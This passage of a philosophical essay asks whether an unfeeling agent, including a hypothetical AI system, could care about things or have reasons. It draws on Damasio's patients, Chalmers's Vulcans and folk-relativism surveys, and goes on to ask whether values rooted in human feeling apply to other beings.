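Another of Damasio's patients had similar brain damage. When Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, the patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, including other engagements and the likely weather. Damasio finally told him to come on the second date, and the patient agreed at once.

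According to Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis*, people learn to associate certain choices with bodily feelings, such as a tightening of the stomach, and these feelings quickly steer them away from some options and towards others. Without them, a person may keep comparing options long after it has stopped being useful. If that held for every rational agent, one without feelings might never make even a trivial choice.

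### Four decks of cards

Damasio's group tested this explanation with the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, choosing one of four decks each time. Nobody tells them how the decks differ.

- **Decks A and B** pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in penalties. The player loses $250.
- **Decks C and D** pay $50 a card, and every ten cards bring $250 in penalties. The player gains $250.

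In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues reported on ten healthy players and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They measured how much the players sweated. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before they reached for the bad decks, and started to avoid those decks before they could explain why. The patients never developed this response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

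In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the game with healthy players and questioned them more carefully. The players could report the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. So perhaps healthy people choose well because they know which decks are better, and we don't need unconscious feelings to explain their choices.

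Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reply in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that the new study didn't include patients or measure skin responses, and that their hypothesis is about what happens between knowing and acting. This is a fair defence, since the most striking patients in the original study knew what to do and didn't do it. But it gives up much of what was interesting about the claim that bodily responses guide people before they consciously know what to do.

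The patients' behaviour also has a simpler explanation. The bad decks look attractive at first because their heavy penalties come later. When the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that players met the penalties early, patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. This suggests that they have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay, which may have little to do with a general need for feelings.

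### Smothering the baby

Elliot and the card players had trouble pursuing their own interests. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied what six patients with this kind of damage think about other people's interests. According to Science News' *Feeling Right from Wrong*, the researchers used 50 imaginary dilemmas, some moral and some not, and compared the patients with 12 healthy adults and 12 other people with brain damage.

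In one well-known dilemma of this type, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill everyone they find, and a baby starts to cry. Should you smother it to save the others? The patients were more willing than the comparison groups to accept this kind of sacrifice, but they didn't approve of harm in general. A 2018 review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, concludes that such patients usually judge normally unless a dilemma involves seriously injuring someone with their own hands. The review adds that they tend to judge by results and overlook intentions, so they assess accidents and failed attempts to hurt someone in unusual ways.

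The patients feel less but still want to save as many people as possible, so perhaps a rational agent could care about others without emotion. Damasio, who worked on the study, told Science News that people can reach a verdict on such dilemmas by reasoning alone, by feeling alone or by combining the two.

The study can't show that anyone judges by reason alone, because the patients still have emotions. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes damage to this region as blunting people's feelings in some respects while making them react more strongly to events. In another experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel, a colleague of Damasio's, found that such patients were more likely than other people to reject unfair offers of money, even though rejecting an offer left them with nothing. An agent that wanted money but had no feelings would presumably accept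 those offers.

The patients' answers also don't show that they care more than other people about the total number of lives saved. They might care about the villagers as much as anyone but be less horrified by smothering the baby. Skin responses support this reading. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma are less likely to accept harm for the greater good, and the patients accept it without first showing such a response. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. People with this damage showed more arousal than usual and were less willing to harm one person to save several.

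These studies give good reason to think that feelings influence what people decide and how well they act on their decisions, but they are weak evidence about other kinds of agents. Cutting a bicycle's brake cable disables the brake, but another bicycle may have a brake that needs no cable. Elliot's brain had relied on emotions for more than thirty years. The guest might instead have a rule to stop deliberating after two minutes and take the best option it has found, tossing a coin to break a tie. With that rule, it would have chosen an appointment long before Damasio's patient did.

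A chess program chooses among thousands of moves without any sign of Elliot's trouble, but few people think it cares whether it wins. So the ability to choose efficiently isn't enough for the argument about jokes.

### Joyless scientists

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes *philosophical Vulcans*, a more promising example than a chess program. They are conscious and can see, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The name comes from *Star Trek*, although the television Vulcans don't qualify, because they have emotions that they have learned to control. As far as Chalmers knows, no human being qualifies either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, can't feel physical pain and has little or no experience of fear or sadness, but she has plenty of positive feelings.

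Chalmers thinks killing a Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human being. Whether a Vulcan has any reason to care about jokes is a separate question. But Chalmers's argument relies on the claim that Vulcans could want to advance science or help their families, and the guest's defender needs a similar claim.

Kant seems to have doubted that a rational agent without feeling could care about anything. In a lecture that Chalmers quotes, Kant says that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know objects without being moved by them, and that "everything would be the same to them". This is surprising because Kant also thought reason could produce respect for the moral law by itself.

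Chalmers gives several reasons for thinking that Vulcans could have desires. One is that people do many ordinary things that bring them no pleasure. A man who puts the bins out may feel nothing about doing it. But he does it because he doesn't want the kitchen to smell, and he does have feelings about the smell. The example shows that people can take a step towards a goal without feeling anything about that step, but it leaves open whether they could have all their goals without feelings.

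Neuroscience offers better evidence. Chalmers cites the distinction that Kent Berridge and others draw between "wanting" and "liking", which depend on different brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, will starve next to a bowl of food, although they still lick their lips when sugar is put in their mouths. In other experiments, electrical stimulation makes rats eat more but show no more enjoyment. So an animal can pursue food more eagerly without liking it more.

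But the stimulated rats can still enjoy things, so they don't show that an animal with no capacity for enjoyment could want something. Their wanting may also be emotional, because it is an urgent drive with a goal, which is close to how D'Arms and Jacobson define a natural emotion. If craving counts as an emotion, an agent that craves minerals isn't dispassionate.

Chalmers relies mainly on another kind of desire. A Vulcan might want to advance science because they judge it important, without any craving or hope of enjoyment. Chalmers says that someone could define caring as a feeling, and then Vulcans wouldn't care about anything. They would still value things, since they would think those things important and organise their lives around them.

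### The man who turns on radios

Declan Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies that Vulcans have desires. He uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, but is just disposed to turn radios on. Smithies assumes this isn't a mere reflex, since the man wouldn't press the button if he thought it would set off a bomb.

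Smithies's argument is roughly this:

1. If you want something for its own sake, you have at least some reason to pursue it.
2. The man's disposition gives him no reason at all to turn on radios.
3. So being disposed to pursue something isn't enough for wanting it.
4. What the man lacks is a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought of radios being on.
5. Vulcans never feel pleasure, so they don't want anything either, whatever they pursue.

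The first three steps are persuasive. If someone asked the man why he bothered, he would have nothing to say. The fourth step is more doubtful, because one could also say that the man lacks the thought that turning on radios is good. Quinn himself said something like this, and this view would suit Chalmers, whose Vulcans have many thoughts about what is good.

Smithies thinks such thoughts can't justify the man's behaviour on their own. Suppose the man came to believe, for no reason, that it is valuable for radios to be on. That belief wouldn't make his behaviour any more sensible. If he had a good reason for the belief, that reason would justify turning on radios, and the belief would only pass the justification along. Smithies thinks pleasure can end this chain of reasons, because people can be pleased about something without any further reason to be.

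Chalmers replies that the same argument would cause trouble for mathematics. A mathematician's belief in a theorem may rest on other beliefs, but those must rest on something too. Most people suppose that some beliefs need no further support, or that beliefs can support one another, rather than concluding that only feelings can justify mathematics. Chalmers thinks beliefs about value are no harder to justify.

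This is a good answer to the regress, but it helps most if there are truths about value that an unfeeling mind could grasp. People widely agree about what such a mind could prove in mathematics, but the guest can't prove that its quartz is worth keeping. It could still argue that its beliefs support one another, much as Street's coherent eccentrics can.

Smithies's conclusion is also open to question. Suppose the man now feels a warm glow whenever he imagines a room full of radios playing to nobody. We would understand him better, but it isn't obvious that he would have much more reason to turn them on. Johnston's distinction between an urge to count lamp posts and the felt appeal of the sea suggests that a feeling helps only if it presents something as worth having. If that is what matters, a thought that did the same might help as much.

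Luke Roelofs, whose position falls between those of Chalmers and Smithies, holds that what matters is *motivating consciousness*, meaning any conscious state that presents its subject with a reason to act. Pain is such a state because it makes stopping the pain seem called for. A conscious judgement that science is worth advancing might be another. A bare disposition to turn on radios wouldn't count, because it causes movement without presenting a reason to act. Smithies notes that Roelofs officially leaves open which kinds of consciousness can motivate in this way, and therefore whether Vulcans have motivating consciousness.

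Chalmers finds this view far more plausible than one that requires pleasure or pain, though he worries that it excludes beings that think but have no motives at all. Roelofs's focus is the right one for the dinner guest. We need to know whether anything seems to the guest to be worth doing and, if so, whether that seeming is already a feeling. A person following a proof can see without any emotion that the next line has to be there, but she may also be content to close the book without writing it down. Someone who thinks the guest cares about its minerals has to suppose that its sense of what is called for involves no more emotion than hers but still moves it to act.

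### Goods that leave their owner cold

Chalmers's Vulcans are conscious, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask in *Artificial Persons* whether an agent with no experience of any kind could have a good of its own. They argue that an AI system without experience could in principle be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense, though they don't think present systems qualify. For Rawls, a person must have a sense of justice and be able to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, which includes the ends and attachments she values for their own sake.

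Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see no reason why having a conception of the good should require experience. They mention an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether she is happy. She plainly has such a conception, although her own happiness has no place in it.

The example doesn't show that the artist would have the same conception of the good if she had never felt anything, which is what their argument needs. She doesn't aim at pleasant feelings, but she would probably be devastated if her canvases burned. Her feelings can be part of what makes the work matter to her even though she isn't working for them.

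They consider an objection of this kind. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that what is good for someone must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. The critic says that an agent without experience finds nothing compelling or attractive, so nothing would be good *for* it, even if it reliably got what it aimed at. Smithies uses a version of this principle against Vulcans.

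Howells-Whitaker and Lazar offer three replies. One is that some philosophers reject Railton's principle and think, for example, that developing your abilities is good for you whatever your attitude to it. This could give the guest a good of its own, but it wouldn't help show that the guest cares about anything. It would even suggest that comedy might be good for the guest even though the guest is indifferent to it.

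A more useful reply is that being alienated from something might mean that it doesn't fit your own values and projects, regardless of how you feel. The guest's minerals could fit its projects perfectly. In a note, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that a system without experience might be alienated if its underlying processes failed to serve the values it identified as its own. If the guest said that nothing mattered more than its quartz but put all its effort into polishing spoons, we would have some reason to say that it was alienated from the quartz, without needing to know whether it felt anything.

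Howells-Whitaker and Lazar regard their remaining reply as the deepest. People object to theories that impose goods on someone because each of us has authority over our own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it would be perverse to turn this objection against an agent that can state and revise its own view of its good. If a system says that certain pursuits are good for it, they think we would be paternalistic to insist otherwise merely because it has no experiences.

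That may be a sensible principle for a state that has to deal with people who disagree about the nature of the mind, but it can't settle whether the system cares. Only someone with a good of her own can be treated paternalistically, and the critic doubts that the system has one. A spreadsheet has no good of its own, so it isn't paternalistic to ignore a cell containing the words "I want to make a profit".

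Rawls also says that people's attachments to others give rise to "devotions and affections". Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that an agent without affections could still reliably take other people's flourishing into account for its own sake. "Valuing others does not reduce to having warm feelings toward them," they write. A parent who gets up for a crying baby at four in the morning can probably value the baby without feeling warm toward it just then, but the parent has usually felt something for the baby at other times, while the agent never has.

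Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that even affection might not require experience. In a footnote, they cite the Stoics and a passing remark by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum to show that we can't just assume an emotion has to be felt. Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements about things that matter to our own lives. She remarks in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) that gods without bodies could "care deeply about something in the world" if they had the right thoughts and intentions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that Nussbaum thinks emotions are at least typically felt.

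Nussbaum's gods aren't quite the agent the rationalist is looking for. If she is right, a god is grieving when it thinks the loss of its minerals is a disaster for it. Such a god would care without bodily feelings, but it would have emotions, since on her theory the thought is the emotion. The guest would then be dispassionate only if nothing mattered to it in this way. Nussbaum's view helps explain how a being without a body could care, but makes it harder to believe that a being could care without emotions.

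### Three things a mineral collector might have

A philosopher who says that the guest "has its own concerns" could mean that it has goals, that it cares about something, or that it has reasons.

Goals are the easiest thing to give an agent without feelings. An agent has a goal if it reliably works toward something and changes its approach when it meets an obstacle. The man with the radios has a goal, and so would a guest that bought better locks after a burglary. The evidence about Elliot doesn't make such an agent hard to imagine.

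Caring requires more than this, though philosophers disagree about what. Kauppinen quotes Blackburn's suggestion that a person's values are the concerns she is also concerned to preserve. By that standard, if the guest refused a procedure that would make it perfectly satisfied with an empty cabinet, its refusal could show that it cared about the minerals. But an agent with nothing more than the goal of keeping minerals safe would refuse too, because after the procedure it would stop guarding them.

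Someone can also care about a thing without having any goal that concerns it. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, beings that have desires about the weather but are never disposed to act on them. They might long for sunshine and be unable even to form a plan. If such beings are possible, caring can't just be pursuing goals more persistently.

Having a reason to do something is also different from caring about it or being moved to do it. If Parfit is right, a man has a reason to avoid his future agony even if he doesn't care about it now. If Smithies is right, the man with the radios has no reason to turn them on, even though he is moved to do so. Chalmers and Smithies could agree about everything a Vulcan scientist does and thinks in her laboratory and still disagree about whether she has any reason to be there.

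If the guest has only goals, its indifference to jokes proves very little about their value. The man with the radios isn't moved by jokes when he reaches for the switch either, and nobody would take that as evidence that jokes lack value. The guest's indifference is more worrying if it really cares about its minerals, or has good reason to guard them, because then jokes would be missing from a life in which something else mattered. Chalmers makes a reasonable case that an agent without feeling could have such a life, provided that judging something important can motivate it without help from feeling. Smithies hasn't refuted this, but nobody has shown that such a life is possible either.

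Even if Smithies is right, a rationalist could still say the guest has moral reasons, since Smithies allows that morality might give people reasons that don't depend on their desires. But the rationalist would then have to defend the moral law directly, and the minerals would no longer support the argument.

The argument about comedy could also use a less extreme guest that loves its minerals, grieves when one breaks and has never been amused. This guest is much easier to believe in because it lacks only one emotion, as S.M. largely lacks fear. It would have no more inherent interest in jokes than the original guest. But its minerals would matter to it because of its feelings, just as jokes matter to the other diners because of theirs, so a rationalist couldn't use the minerals as an example of a value that doesn't depend on emotion.

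## Does a value that begins in human feeling hold only for humans?

The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, but we can use it to measure the depth of a canyon on Mars. Martians could too, though they might have no use for the unit. So a standard that comes from one place can apply everywhere without mattering to everyone. Where a value comes from doesn't by itself show whom it gives reasons to. For example, even if jokes matter to people because people can be amused, it doesn't follow without further argument that jokes could give reasons only to people.

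### Virtue in rags

Hume showed that our feelings can extend beyond our own interests. In the *Treatise* he says that a diligent servant may stir warmer feelings in us than Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, but we don't conclude that the servant has the better character. We also admire an honest and generous man in a dungeon, where he can do nobody any good. Hume calls this "virtue in rags". He thinks we correct our first reactions by taking up the common point of view and considering what a character like this man's tends to do for the people around him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

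The words people use depend on this correction. A man who calls someone his enemy speaks for himself, and his listeners may like the person. But if he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he expects everyone listening to agree, so he has to judge from a position they could also take.

Suppose a harbour master gives the best berths to captains who bribe him. One woman's brother has such a berth, while a shopkeeper in another town has nothing at stake. If both consider how the harbour master treats the people who depend on him, both will condemn him. Their verdict is impartial, although it rests on human sympathy. Hume compares the way we correct for our own position to the way we judge a beautiful face, which pleases us less at twenty paces but which we don't judge less beautiful. We allow for the distance, but we still rely on sight to judge the face.

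The unfeeling visitor could also set aside its own interests, but it would have no sympathy to judge with. If it took over the harbour and sold the berths, the humans could condemn it as they condemned the harbour master. But, as with Caligula, it wouldn't follow that the visitor had a reason to stop. When people ask whether a human value "applies" to the visitor, they may be asking whether we can judge the visitor by it or whether it gives the visitor a reason to act. Hume's common point of view supports answering yes to the first question but doesn't settle the second.

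### Scrub the kitchen or drug the cooks

Disgust is a good test because there is a simple proposal that "disgusting" describes what somebody would feel. The proposal has at least three versions, two of which apply the flexible and rigid standards for "red" to disgust.

- Personal: a thing is disgusting if it disgusts whoever is judging it.
- Flexible: a thing is disgusting if it would disgust humans as they are in the situation we are considering.
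- Rigid: a thing is disgusting if it would disgust humans as they actually are now.

In one story, our descendants evolve to love rotting meat. In another, humans stay as they are, but Martians relish rotting meat and retch at the smell of fresh bread.

| Definition | Our descendants love rotting meat | Martians love rotting meat and hate bread |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | We can truly call their meat disgusting, and they can truly deny it | Martians can truly call bread disgusting, and we can truly deny it |
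| Flexible | Their meat isn't disgusting, and we have to agree | The meat is disgusting and the bread isn't, whoever is speaking |
| Rigid | Their meat is still disgusting | The meat is disgusting and the bread isn't, whoever is speaking |

Under the personal definition, a human and a Martian who argue about bread don't actually disagree. Both can be right, like two people who say "I'm hungry" and "I'm not". The same is true of two humans arguing about a cheese.

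The flexible definition implies that one can make a filthy kitchen less disgusting either by scrubbing it or by drugging everyone into enjoying filth. This seems wrong, since the drug would change the people and leave the kitchen as it was. Blackburn raises a similar objection about a world that approves of cruelty. According to Kauppinen, Wiggins answers such objections by fixing our actual sensibilities as the starting point, so imagined reversals of feeling make no difference.

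The rigid definition does this for disgust, but it keeps only our verdict stable. If our descendants adopt a rigid definition, they will fix it to their own responses, just as they use "now" to mean their own time. They can then say truly that their dinner isn't disgusting. It would still be true that the dinner would have disgusted their ancestors, but this is unlikely to put them off eating it.

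A Martian cook who has learned English could accept the rigid definition of "disgusting", which covers whatever would disgust humans as they now are. If a human told him that his meat was disgusting, he would agree. He could add that Martian has a similar word for whatever would disgust Martians as they now are, and that it applies to the human's sandwich. Both would be right, and both could keep eating because neither is disgusted by his own food.

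Chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Anybody can learn this, and it would remain true of dogs as they are now even if future dogs could digest chocolate. It gives a person a reason to keep chocolate away from dogs, but no reason to give it up herself. Similarly, the cook has a reason not to serve rotting meat to human guests if he wants them to enjoy the evening. That reason comes from his hospitality, not from any inherent interest in what disgusts humans.

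A rigid definition of "disgusting" settles which things count as disgusting, but it doesn't show that a creature with different feelings should avoid them. Because "disgusting" is our word, our standard is the right one for the cook to use when he speaks English. But if having a word for something were enough to give other species reasons, the Martians could give us a reason to stop eating bread by teaching us their word.

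### What the meat deserves

All three definitions leave too little room for mistakes. Kauppinen raises this objection to the view that an act is wrong if normal people in normal conditions would disapprove of it. On that view, such people could never be mistaken about what is wrong, and they obviously can be. Sentimentalists can reply that only the responses of good judges count, but then they have to say what makes someone a good judge. If a good judge is a person who disapproves of what is wrong, the definition is circular. McDowell and Wiggins accept the circularity and ask instead whether an act merits disapproval.

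If we replace "would disgust" with "merits disgust", it matters how our descendants came to love the meat. Perhaps they evolved stomachs that can live on carrion, as vultures do. Or perhaps a chemical leak dulled everyone's sense of smell, and the meat makes them as ill as it would make us. The flexible definition implies that the meat isn't disgusting in either case, and the rigid definition implies that it is disgusting in both. Someone who asks what merits disgust can say that the people with a dulled sense of smell are failing to be disgusted by something that deserves it, while the people with new stomachs are missing nothing. She might be wrong, since sentimentalists don't think the disgusting is simply whatever makes us ill, but under the other two definitions she couldn't even raise the question.

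The Martian cook is harder to deal with, because "merits disgust" doesn't specify whose disgust. If the meat merits disgust from humans, the cook can agree and keep eating. If it merits disgust from every creature capable of disgust, he is wrong to relish it. But he could claim that bread merits disgust in the same way. He and the human would then really contradict each other, and they would need something besides their own disgust to settle the matter. The human could point to bacteria in the meat, but these don't harm Martians. It is hard to think of a better reason, so for food the narrower reading seems right.

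Humans and Martians could discuss shame more fully. If a Martian denied knowing an old friend to impress a new one, a human could point to what the old friend had done for him and how that friend must have felt. If the Martian valued friendship, he might come to see the act as shameful by thinking about those facts. This shows that a value can begin in human feeling and still be open to argument with outsiders who have something like that feeling, though it doesn't prove that shamefulness is the same for both species.

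The visitor can't feel disgust, so it makes no mistake by not feeling it, even if rotting meat merits disgust from every creature that can. If a value gives the visitor a reason, it must be a reason to do something, such as keep its mining equipment out of the canyon, rather than to feel something.

### The last man

Callicott's view of the Devil's Hole pupfish fits the rigid pattern well. He calls its value *anthropogenic*, meaning that humans generate it, and uses "anthropocentric" only for value that serves human interests. Parents' love for a new baby is similarly their own feeling, directed at the baby. Callicott traces this capacity to the social feelings that Hume described and Darwin explained. On his account, people first extended these feelings to their families and tribes and could extend them to the whole community of living things.

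Holmes Rolston, another American environmental philosopher, thinks this still gives humans too large a part. He complains that Callicott's view treats us as if we carried a lamp that lights up value wherever we go. Rolston thinks organisms had value long before anyone appreciated them. A plant repairs its wounds and defends its life, so things can go well or badly for it even if nobody is there to mind. He liked to tell how a campground in the Rocky Mountains, which used to ask visitors to leave the flowers for others to enjoy, put up new signs that said "Let the flowers live!"

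Rolston is surely right that things can go well or badly for a plant without us, but it is less clear that this gives anyone a reason to help it. The philosopher John O'Neill pointed out that a gardener can know what makes greenfly flourish and use that knowledge to get rid of them. The unfeeling visitor could likewise learn everything that is good for a forest and treat it only as information. Rolston's argument also works much better for the pupfish than for the canyon's bare rock, which has no life to defend, although he thinks landscapes have value because they produce living things.

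The best-known test of these views comes from the Australian philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan). His 1973 paper "Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?" imagines the last man on Earth, who has survived the collapse of civilisation and sets about destroying every living thing he can, perhaps painlessly. There is nobody left for him to harm, and no future generation will miss the forests. Routley was arguing against the principle that people may do as they like as long as they don't harm others or themselves. The last man does nothing wrong by that principle, but most people feel that he does.

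The last man example is a good objection to the idea that nature matters only because it benefits people, but Callicott can explain why the last man destroys something valuable. On Callicott's view, a forest's value depends on human valuers, so the last man can argue that the forest will soon have no value, since he is the only valuer left and he doesn't care for trees. But his argument depends on a flexible standard. On a rigid one, the forest has value if it merits awe or love from people as we are now, and this will be as true after his death as it is today. Robert Elliot has defended a theory of nature's value along these lines.

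We may also be reacting to the man more than to the loss, since anyone who spends his last days killing trees seems like a vandal. To separate the two, we can replace him with an asteroid that strikes the Earth a century after the last human has died. Many people would still think it better if the asteroid missed. G.E. Moore relied on a similar reaction in *Principia Ethica* (1903), when he asked readers to compare a world of great beauty with a heap of filth containing everything "most disgusting to us". He thought the beautiful world would be better even if nobody ever saw either.

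Moore took this to show that beauty has value apart from anyone's experience of it. But he describes the heap by how it strikes us, which suggests that we are judging a world we aren't in by our own standards. A Martian could do the same with his standards, and might prefer an empty world of carrion to an empty world of bakeries. Both preferences are coherent and extend far beyond the lives of those who hold them, but neither gives the other species a reason to share it.

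Suppose the visitor takes the last man's place. All the humans are dead, and it wants to mine the canyon. Today we can say that this would destroy something magnificent, and we have a reason to prevent it, perhaps by getting the visitor to promise to stay away. The canyon's value outlasts us, but unless there is some reason besides awe to preserve it, the visitor has no reason of its own to leave the canyon alone once any promise has lapsed.

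On a rigid standard, the last copy of a comic novel would still be funny in a world with nobody to read it. Yet many people would probably mind less if the last man burned the novel than if he burned the forest, because a novel is for readers and none would be left. So even for creatures with a sense of humour, the fact that something is funny isn't always a reason to preserve it.

### A Pentar's opinion of a stabbing

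Philosophers often say that ordinary people take moral judgements to hold for everyone. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues tested this in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), using scenarios that included extraterrestrials. In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who stabs a passer-by to test a new knife. In each case, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible.

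For some of the students, this other judge was Sam, who goes to their college and enjoys watching football. For others it was a Mamilon, from an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon. The rest read about a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. In a later study, 61 students at the College of Charleston considered all three judges side by side.

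Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, repeated the experiment online with 610 US residents, each of whom considered one pair of judges. The average ratings were:

| Who thinks the act is permissible | Sarkissian and colleagues, separate groups | Sarkissian and colleagues, side by side | Sousa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American student | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
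| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Each time, the stranger the judge, the less people insist that somebody must be wrong. Sarkissian and colleagues found a similar, weaker pattern among 151 students in Singapore. In another of their studies, whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian made little difference compared with who the judge was.

People don't accept that Mamilons are right about everything. When 88 students at Duke University considered disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon, their average rating was 3.3 for moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to rob the Red Cross to pay for a holiday. It was 5.5 for factual questions, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

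Sousa and colleagues suspected that people were excusing the Pentar for a different reason. Participants may have assumed that it didn't understand what had happened, since a being who knew nothing of pain might think the passer-by had agreed to the stabbing. If so, the Pentar and the classmate were judging different acts, and both could be right without any relativism. Participants' agreement that the second judge understood that the victim didn't want to be harmed fell from 5.7 for the American to 3.4 for the Pentar. But when Sousa and colleagues allowed for this assumption, it explained only part of the Pentar's more lenient treatment.

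The third study in *Folk Moral Objectivism* is the closest to the dinner guest case. Its 238 participants were told about a Pentar who thinks the stabbing isn't wrong. The study varied whether Pentars feel love, friendship, pleasure and pain, and whether they understand that humans dislike being stabbed because it hurts. When the Pentar had both the feelings and the understanding, 74% said that only the American was correct. That fell to 70% when it understood without feeling anything, and to 48% when it did neither.

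So most people wouldn't call an unfeeling alien correct about a stabbing merely because it was unfeeling. But the lack of feeling may have made some difference. When the Pentar lost its feelings but kept its understanding, the share who said that both judges were correct rose from 6% to 23%, while the share who said there was no truth of the matter fell from 19% to 7%. Sousa and colleagues counted both answers as non-objectivist, so this shift didn't show up in their main comparison. Each group had fewer than 80 people, so the shift is only tentative evidence.

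It is also unclear what these answers measure. In *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) point out that someone who thinks morality depends on culture should also say that, when two people from the same culture disagree about a moral issue, one of them is mistaken. They also doubt that all participants have a view about anything as abstract as objective moral truth. They designed their own survey, reported in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, to avoid such problems, and most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. In one experiment they review, making people feel disgusted made them more inclined to treat their judgements of other cultures' practices as objective. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to use such opinions as evidence, though Pölzler and Wright aren't sure the finding would replicate.

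### Nightingales and Brussels sprouts

None of these studies tested the case of a Pentar and a joke, and the closest research concerns beauty. Cova and Pain, in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (2012), gave 30 people in Paris short stories in which two friends from different cultures, Agathe and Ulrich, disagree. In one, they hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its song beautiful while Ulrich says it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that only one friend was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to talk of being right because everyone is entitled to an opinion.

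Each participant judged nine disagreements about beauty (three about artworks, three about natural things and three about people), three about facts and three about taste. Cova and Pain gave a point for each answer that just one friend was right, so scores for each kind of case ran from 0 to 3. All three beauty scores were below 1.5, and they didn't differ significantly from the taste scores. A second group of 30 did much the same with "ugly". Its comparison cases included whether Brussels sprouts are disgusting, the closest this research comes to the example of the Martian's bread.

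Cova and Pain then asked 20 other people to think of a work of art they found beautiful and to imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only two said one person would be right and the other wrong. These are small groups, but Cova et al. later questioned over 2,000 people in 19 countries and again found that most didn't treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone. If these findings are right, Kant misdescribed what most people mean when they call a building beautiful.

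The answer about being entitled to an opinion may have made the result look clearer than it is. A person can be entitled to a wrong opinion, and someone who chose that answer may only have wanted to be polite about Ulrich. It would be useful to know how many people would have chosen it without the last sentence.

Cova and Pain also explain why people might argue about a joke without thinking that it is funny for everybody. Suppose some friends don't laugh at a pun because they haven't understood it, but laugh once the others explain it. The friends who explain it don't have to assume that there is a single correct verdict on the pun, only that the missing information might change the others' minds. This account fits less well when everybody understands the joke and they still disagree about whether it deserved the laugh.

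Sarkissian and colleagues begin their paper with two people who disagree about whether 2,377 is a prime number. It would still be prime if every student at Baruch College had said that both could be right. Similarly, a survey about stabbing or beauty can show what people assume when they make a judgement, but not whether the assumption is true. Mackie, for example, held that ordinary speakers wrongly assume that their values are objective. Someone else could think that speakers claim little objectivity for their values, and still agree with Nagel that everyone has a reason to relieve pain.

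If the disgusting is what would disgust humans as they are now, we can find out what is disgusting by studying what disgusts humans. Surveys of their opinions about disagreements with Martians wouldn't tell us that, but they could help show what people mean by "disgusting", and so whether the personal or the rigid definition is closer to ordinary use. As the Martian cook shows, someone can fully accept what speakers claim when they call a food disgusting and still have no reason to change what they eat.
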